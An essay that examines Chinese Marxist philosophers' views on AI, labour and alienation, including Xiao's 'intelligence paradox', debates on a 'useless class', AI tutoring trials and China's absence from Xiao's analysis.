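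Yu's defence rests partly on a definition. If abstract labour means human labour, no machine can create value, whatever it does. Yet Yu says only that AI cannot become a subject of production "at least at the present stage", which suggests that the answer could change with better machines. Under this definition the lower figure stands however good machines become, but the definition doesn't settle whether a future machine would be a worker in other respects.

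### Whose intelligence is it?

Liu Fangxi (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offers a different reason for not treating AI as a new party. In *自动社会机械大脑* ("An automatic social mechanical brain"), Liu compares three tools with which people produce intelligence:

| Tool | Biological | Belongs to one person | Produces intelligence automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual's brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
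| Writing and other symbols | No | No | No |
| AI | No | No | Yes |

The comparison describes more exactly the in-between position that Xiao noticed. AI works automatically, like a brain, and holds what many people have contributed, like a library. Liu thinks that its automatic operation misleads people into calling it non-human. Nobody calls the knowledge in books non-human, although it too exists outside any one person's body. In Liu's view, machine intelligence is non-personal but still human, because society is human. Liu therefore sees the danger in the few people who monopolize AI, not in the machine.

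On this account, Claude's translation of Bun drew on the accumulated skill of many programmers, and "silicon-based labour" is a misleading name for their work. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks of AI as an alien intelligence, but it does not show that a model could never be a subject. A child also gets her language and most of her knowledge from other people, and we still regard her as a new person with purposes of her own. We can know that an ability came from other people and still not know who is exercising it. To deny that the model is a subject, Liu would need to add something like Xiao's point that a dead thing has no purposes until people give it some.

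## Do intelligent machines diminish people or free them?

Liu Fangxi thinks the danger of AI comes from the few people who monopolize it, and Xiao had reached a similar view by 2019. He describes people's fears about intelligent machines in the second half of the 2019 paper on *Capital*. He thinks some of these fears are exaggerated and blames capitalist ownership for most of the harm that remains.

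### Inferior hands and inferior brains

Xiao traces people's unease about AI to what workers felt beside the first factory machines. Marx described a race between steam and human muscle that muscle could not win, and machines also shaped straight edges and true circles more exactly than the most skilled workers could by hand. Workers came to feel inferior to the machines, and someone who watches a computer finish a long calculation in a moment can likewise feel that her brain is inferior.

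Factory workers also had to obey the machine's rhythm. In 2019 Xiao saw a milder form of this among programmers, who had to put everything into algorithms, and among users, who had to follow exact procedures. He writes that people have to think like a machine to some extent to use such a system. Chatbots that accept ordinary sentences have since eased this burden, without any general change in who owns the technology.

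Workers lost dignity as well. A skill that a craftsman might have spent years acquiring lost its market value once a machine could do the job. Xiao says that machines devalued the human hand in this way, and that AI now devalues the human brain. People argued about this whenever a program beat a champion, as Deep Blue did at chess in 1997 and AlphaGo did at Go in 2016.

Xiao expects people to get over most of these feelings. Nobody feels humiliated that a crane can lift more than they can, since people built it for that purpose, and he sees no more reason to compete with a computer at arithmetic. Accidents do not make him hostile to the technology either. When a machine kills people, he says, we blame those who managed it badly, and nobody goes back to making everything by hand. This comparison depends on his premise that machines only look stronger than people and ultimately stay under human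 control. That premise held for cranes and boilers, which had no ability to prevent people from switching them off.

He takes the loss of mental freedom much more seriously. The factory machine mainly restricted the body, but AI used for profit can restrict thought, and people may not notice. Shops study their customers' tastes and push goods at them. Firms steal personal data, and media owners feed the public flattering accounts of capitalism that enclose people in "information cocoons". Brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people move a robot arm, could also give others access to a person's unspoken thoughts. Xiao thinks implanted chips might one day send signals that steer those thoughts. People would then live in an "electronic panopticon", a version of the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

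Xiao does not conclude that people should oppose AI. He cites Mao Zedong, who described machine-breaking as an early stage of the workers' struggle, when workers saw only the surface of capitalism. He thinks ethical limits on AI will not be enough if its owners still develop it only for gain. Yuan Wei likewise holds that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people use it, which depends on how a society organizes production. Wang Yaqi, by contrast, thinks some of the risk comes from AI's intelligence itself.

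### The useless class

The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that AI would create a "useless class" of people with no economic role. Xiao replies that this is how owners of capital see workers. To them, a worker is useless when no owner can profit from hiring him, whatever else he can do. Marx compared such a worker to paper money that has gone out of circulation.

Suppose 100 people in a furniture factory each work 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the total weekly work needed for the same output from 4,000 hours to 400. A private owner can keep ten people full-time and dismiss the other 90. If the 100 workers own the factory together, each can work four hours a week and gain 36 hours of free time. Xiao calls the second outcome a "transformation of work" and the people in it a "new useful class". They could, as Marx imagined, hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and write criticism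 after dinner.

The example is simpler than a real factory. The remaining 400 hours might be repair work that only a few specialists can do, and the joint owners might prefer more tables to more leisure. A government could also choose an arrangement between the two that Xiao contrasts, leaving the factory in private hands but taxing the owner to pay everyone a basic income, or shortening the legal working week.

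"Useless" can mean that someone has no income, or that nobody needs what she can do. Common ownership deals well with the first problem and less well with the second. Xiao quotes Marx's description of free work as an enjoyment of life, which comes from Marx's notes on the economist James Mill. In the same notes, Marx describes the satisfaction of having made something that another person needs. A carpenter could still enjoy making a table after machines had met everyone's need for tables, but she would no longer have the satisfaction of meeting that need.

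Jiang Hongqun (2018), in *无产阶级会沦为无用阶级吗?* ("Will the proletariat become a useless class?"), which Xiao lists among his references, reverses Harari's prediction and argues that the useless class of the future will be the bourgeoisie. Even if Jiang is right about which class will eventually become superfluous, the 90 dismissed workers still need a wage in the meantime.

### The intelligence paradox

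In 2021 Xiao worked these harms into a general theory. By a social paradox he means a process whose result contradicts what its cause ought to produce. The "machine paradox" (机器悖论) is that machines able to lighten labour and create wealth brought workers exhaustion and hunger. The "intelligence paradox" (智能悖论) repeats this with AI and adds a conflict over information. Xiao describes five forms of it:

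| Paradox | What AI ought to do | What Xiao says happens under capitalism |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing and monopoly | Spread information, which people can share without using it up | A few platforms keep the data that everyone produces |
| Intelligence and dullness | Make people cleverer | Workers who lose their jobs have less chance to use their minds |
| Lighter and heavier labour | Shorten work | Time spent online becomes unpaid production of data |
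| Wealth and poverty | Make more people better off | The owners' wealth grows far faster than other people's incomes |
| Liberation and enslavement | Turn workers into supervisors of production | Employers and platforms watch people more closely than ever |

The conflict over information arises because firms restrict access to charge for it. They say nobody would produce enough information otherwise, but the restriction stops many people from using what already exists. Xiao's example is Aaron Swartz, an American campaigner for free access to knowledge who downloaded about 4.8 million academic articles. He faced up to 35 years in prison when he took his own life in 2013, aged 26.

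Xiao then argues that exploitation spreads in time and space, because people produce valuable data whenever they search, chat, shop or play a game, which makes the whole internet a factory without walls. Exploitation also reaches the engineers who design and maintain automatic production. A factory with nobody on the shop floor still depends on their work, and Xiao regards them as a main source of its surplus value.

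The second direction is psychological. People gladly hand over their data because they get something they want in return, and they think they are surfing rather than working. Xiao calls this a cleverer kind of exploitation and gives food-delivery riders as another example. Their platform measures how fast they all ride and raises the standard as they improve. If riders cut a typical trip from 40 minutes to 35, for instance, the platform can make 35 the new target, so their extra effort gains them nothing.

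Exploitation also becomes harder to see. A factory worker could see that the machine belonged to someone else. A person who buys a smartphone seems to own her means of production, but she does not own the operating system, the platform or the computing power that turns her data into money.

The riders are Xiao's strongest example, because it is easy to see how the rising target harms them. His claim about happy users is harder to test. If misery is evidence of harsh exploitation and contentment is evidence of subtle exploitation, nothing users report could count against him. He also needs a reason to call their activity labour, since a carpenter whose sawdust is worth money to somebody isn't doing a second job by producing it.

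Xiao ends with a dilemma for workers under capitalism. They remain tools without AI, but lose even that role if AI takes their jobs. He sees no way out except to change the system. He writes that socialism "does not fear" the replacement of jobs, because the wealth that machines create would belong to society, and that communism needs jobs to be replaced.

### New alienation or new confirmation?

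Wang Shuixing rejects the phrase "new alienation" (新异化), which Sun Weiping applied to AI in 2020 and Xiao used in 2021 for people who cannot put down their phones. Wang argues that AI takes over dull and heavy work and leaves people work that needs intuition, feeling and imagination. Wang adds that AI connects people across the world, which enriches their social relations and therefore their essence in Marx's sense. In Wang's view, whatever alienation AI causes will be an interlude in a general advance.

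The two philosophers agree on more than these labels suggest. Wang blames alienation on the capitalist use of AI and says that AI alone will not end it. He had made a similar point about wage labour in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (2021), a paper on AI and the labour theory of value, where he called for a social revolution to accompany the technological one. He also approvingly quotes a passage from a 2017 book by Xiao that credits information technology with giving people more leisure, more choice and more ways to communicate.

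Wang and Xiao judge the present differently. Wang lists the gig and platform economies among the sources of new forms of "free labour", and welcomes the blending of work with leisure. Xiao thinks that platforms trap their riders and that the same blending lets capital exploit people after they have gone home. Neither cites a survey of platform workers, the obvious way to find out who is closer to the truth.

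Wang's optimism also depends on equating the limits of human essence with those of human ability. On this view, every invention enlarges human essence because it lets humanity do something new. But humanity as a whole can become more capable while most individuals become less so. A society with excellent translation software can communicate in more languages even if fewer of its members learn a foreign language. Xiao's paradox of intelligence and dullness allows for this possibility, but Wang does not address it.

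### Skill, dependence and privacy after a change of ownership

Xiao argues that people become dull because they stop using their minds. Those who lose their jobs lose the main place where they exercised their minds, and those who stay may do little more than press buttons. He blames capitalism, but disuse can dull people without it. Suppose the carpenter and her colleagues buy the furniture factory, share the proceeds, dismiss nobody, and install an AI system that designs the joints. If they stop designing joints themselves, they will still forget how, and after ten years they may be unable to tell a good design from a bad one.

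Common ownership would at least give carpenters time to keep up their joinery or learn something they liked better, a choice that a factory hand on someone else's production line doesn't have. Losing some skills does no harm, since few carpenters regret being unable to forge a saw blade. But the joint owners would need enough judgement to direct the system, and they could keep it only by practising.

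Ownership matters to compulsive use in a different way. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to make its product hard to put down. A public owner might not have that reason, although people can become absorbed in a good game whoever owns it.

Xiao's remedy is least convincing for monitoring. In 2019 he wanted people to own and share data in common, but common ownership of a record of someone's movements does not restore her privacy. A single public owner could combine files that rival companies keep apart. People would still need rules about who may look at the data and for what purpose. Xiao also mentions brain-control weapons that he says some Western countries are developing. Governments want weapons for reasons other than profit, so abolishing private profit would not remove their motive.

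### What AI tutors do to learning

Schools and universities provide some evidence about AI's effect on skill, because students can use an AI tutor either to practise or to avoid practising. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports a randomized trial by Google DeepMind and its partners with 1,763 junior secondary students. Over eight weeks, teachers were to use Google's Gemini in about half of their mathematics lessons. The teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, and Gemini was set up to build understanding before giving answers. It asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%.

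Mathematics scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. According to Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the tutor had no effect. Ghahramani reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of students' questions in the first week to 10% in the last. Students who were already strong at mathematics gained most, which fits Xiao's worry that intelligent technology will widen inequalities in ability.

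Using AI more does not always help students learn more. In a randomized trial at a selective university in Chile, a researcher encouraged econometrics students to use an AI assistant made for their course. They reported using it more, but their midterm results did not improve. Before the final exam, guidance on using the assistant to learn led students to treat it more like a tutor and to find it more useful.

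The trials in Sierra Leone and Chile differed in age group, subject and how students used the AI, so the contrast does not prove that teachers made the difference. University study alone does not explain the lack of improvement at midterm either. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science and technology classes, whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Restricting access is not always better. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave an AI tutor to some of 334 university students preparing for an exam. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

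None of these trials compared private with public ownership. The Sierra Leone result counts against a strong reading of Xiao's claim that, under capitalism, only those who monopolize data and algorithms really gain in intelligence from AI, because a private company's product helped ordinary students learn mathematics. But the Gates Foundation and the education ministry supported the trial, so it was not a typical commercial use. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether students will come to depend on such a tutor.

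### The missing case of China

China would be an obvious place to test Xiao's thesis, since its government describes the country as socialist. Yet neither his 2019 nor his 2021 paper discusses a Chinese company, policy or case of AI use. The platforms he names are American, and he attributes mass monitoring to some of the most advanced capitalist countries. He treats delivery riders as an example of capitalism without saying where they work, though they are common in Chinese cities and China's largest delivery platform, Meituan, is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

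Other Chinese scholars make the connection Xiao leaves out. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度* (on the limits of labour's liberation in the age of AI), argue that China can overcome technological alienation through people-centred policy and the state's power to mobilize national resources. Chen Mingsheng (2024), in *人工智能发展、生产方式变化与全体人民共同富裕的实现* (on AI and common prosperity), expects AI to strengthen public enterprises and raise their share of the economy. He thinks this will gradually make something like a basic income necessary and feasible.

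These are expectations about the future, and research on China's present problems is less reassuring. Lu Yan and Gui Lincui (2025), in *人工智能技术对我国就业及收入的影响分析* (on AI, employment and income in China), conclude that AI is very likely to widen income gaps. They also warn that vulnerable groups may find it harder to get work and that workers may lack adequate protection. Wang Ke (2024), in *人工智能在消除脑、体劳动差别中的角色、作用及方法论启示* (on AI and the difference between mental and manual labour), treats the emergence of a "useless class" as a real risk. Wang, of the Central Party School in Beijing, wants China to control the direction and speed at which AI replaces human labour.

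Xiao might attribute these problems to the private part of China's economy. China would then practise the "socialist use" of AI only in part, and he would need to say which Chinese institutions already do so and how anyone could tell that they free people.
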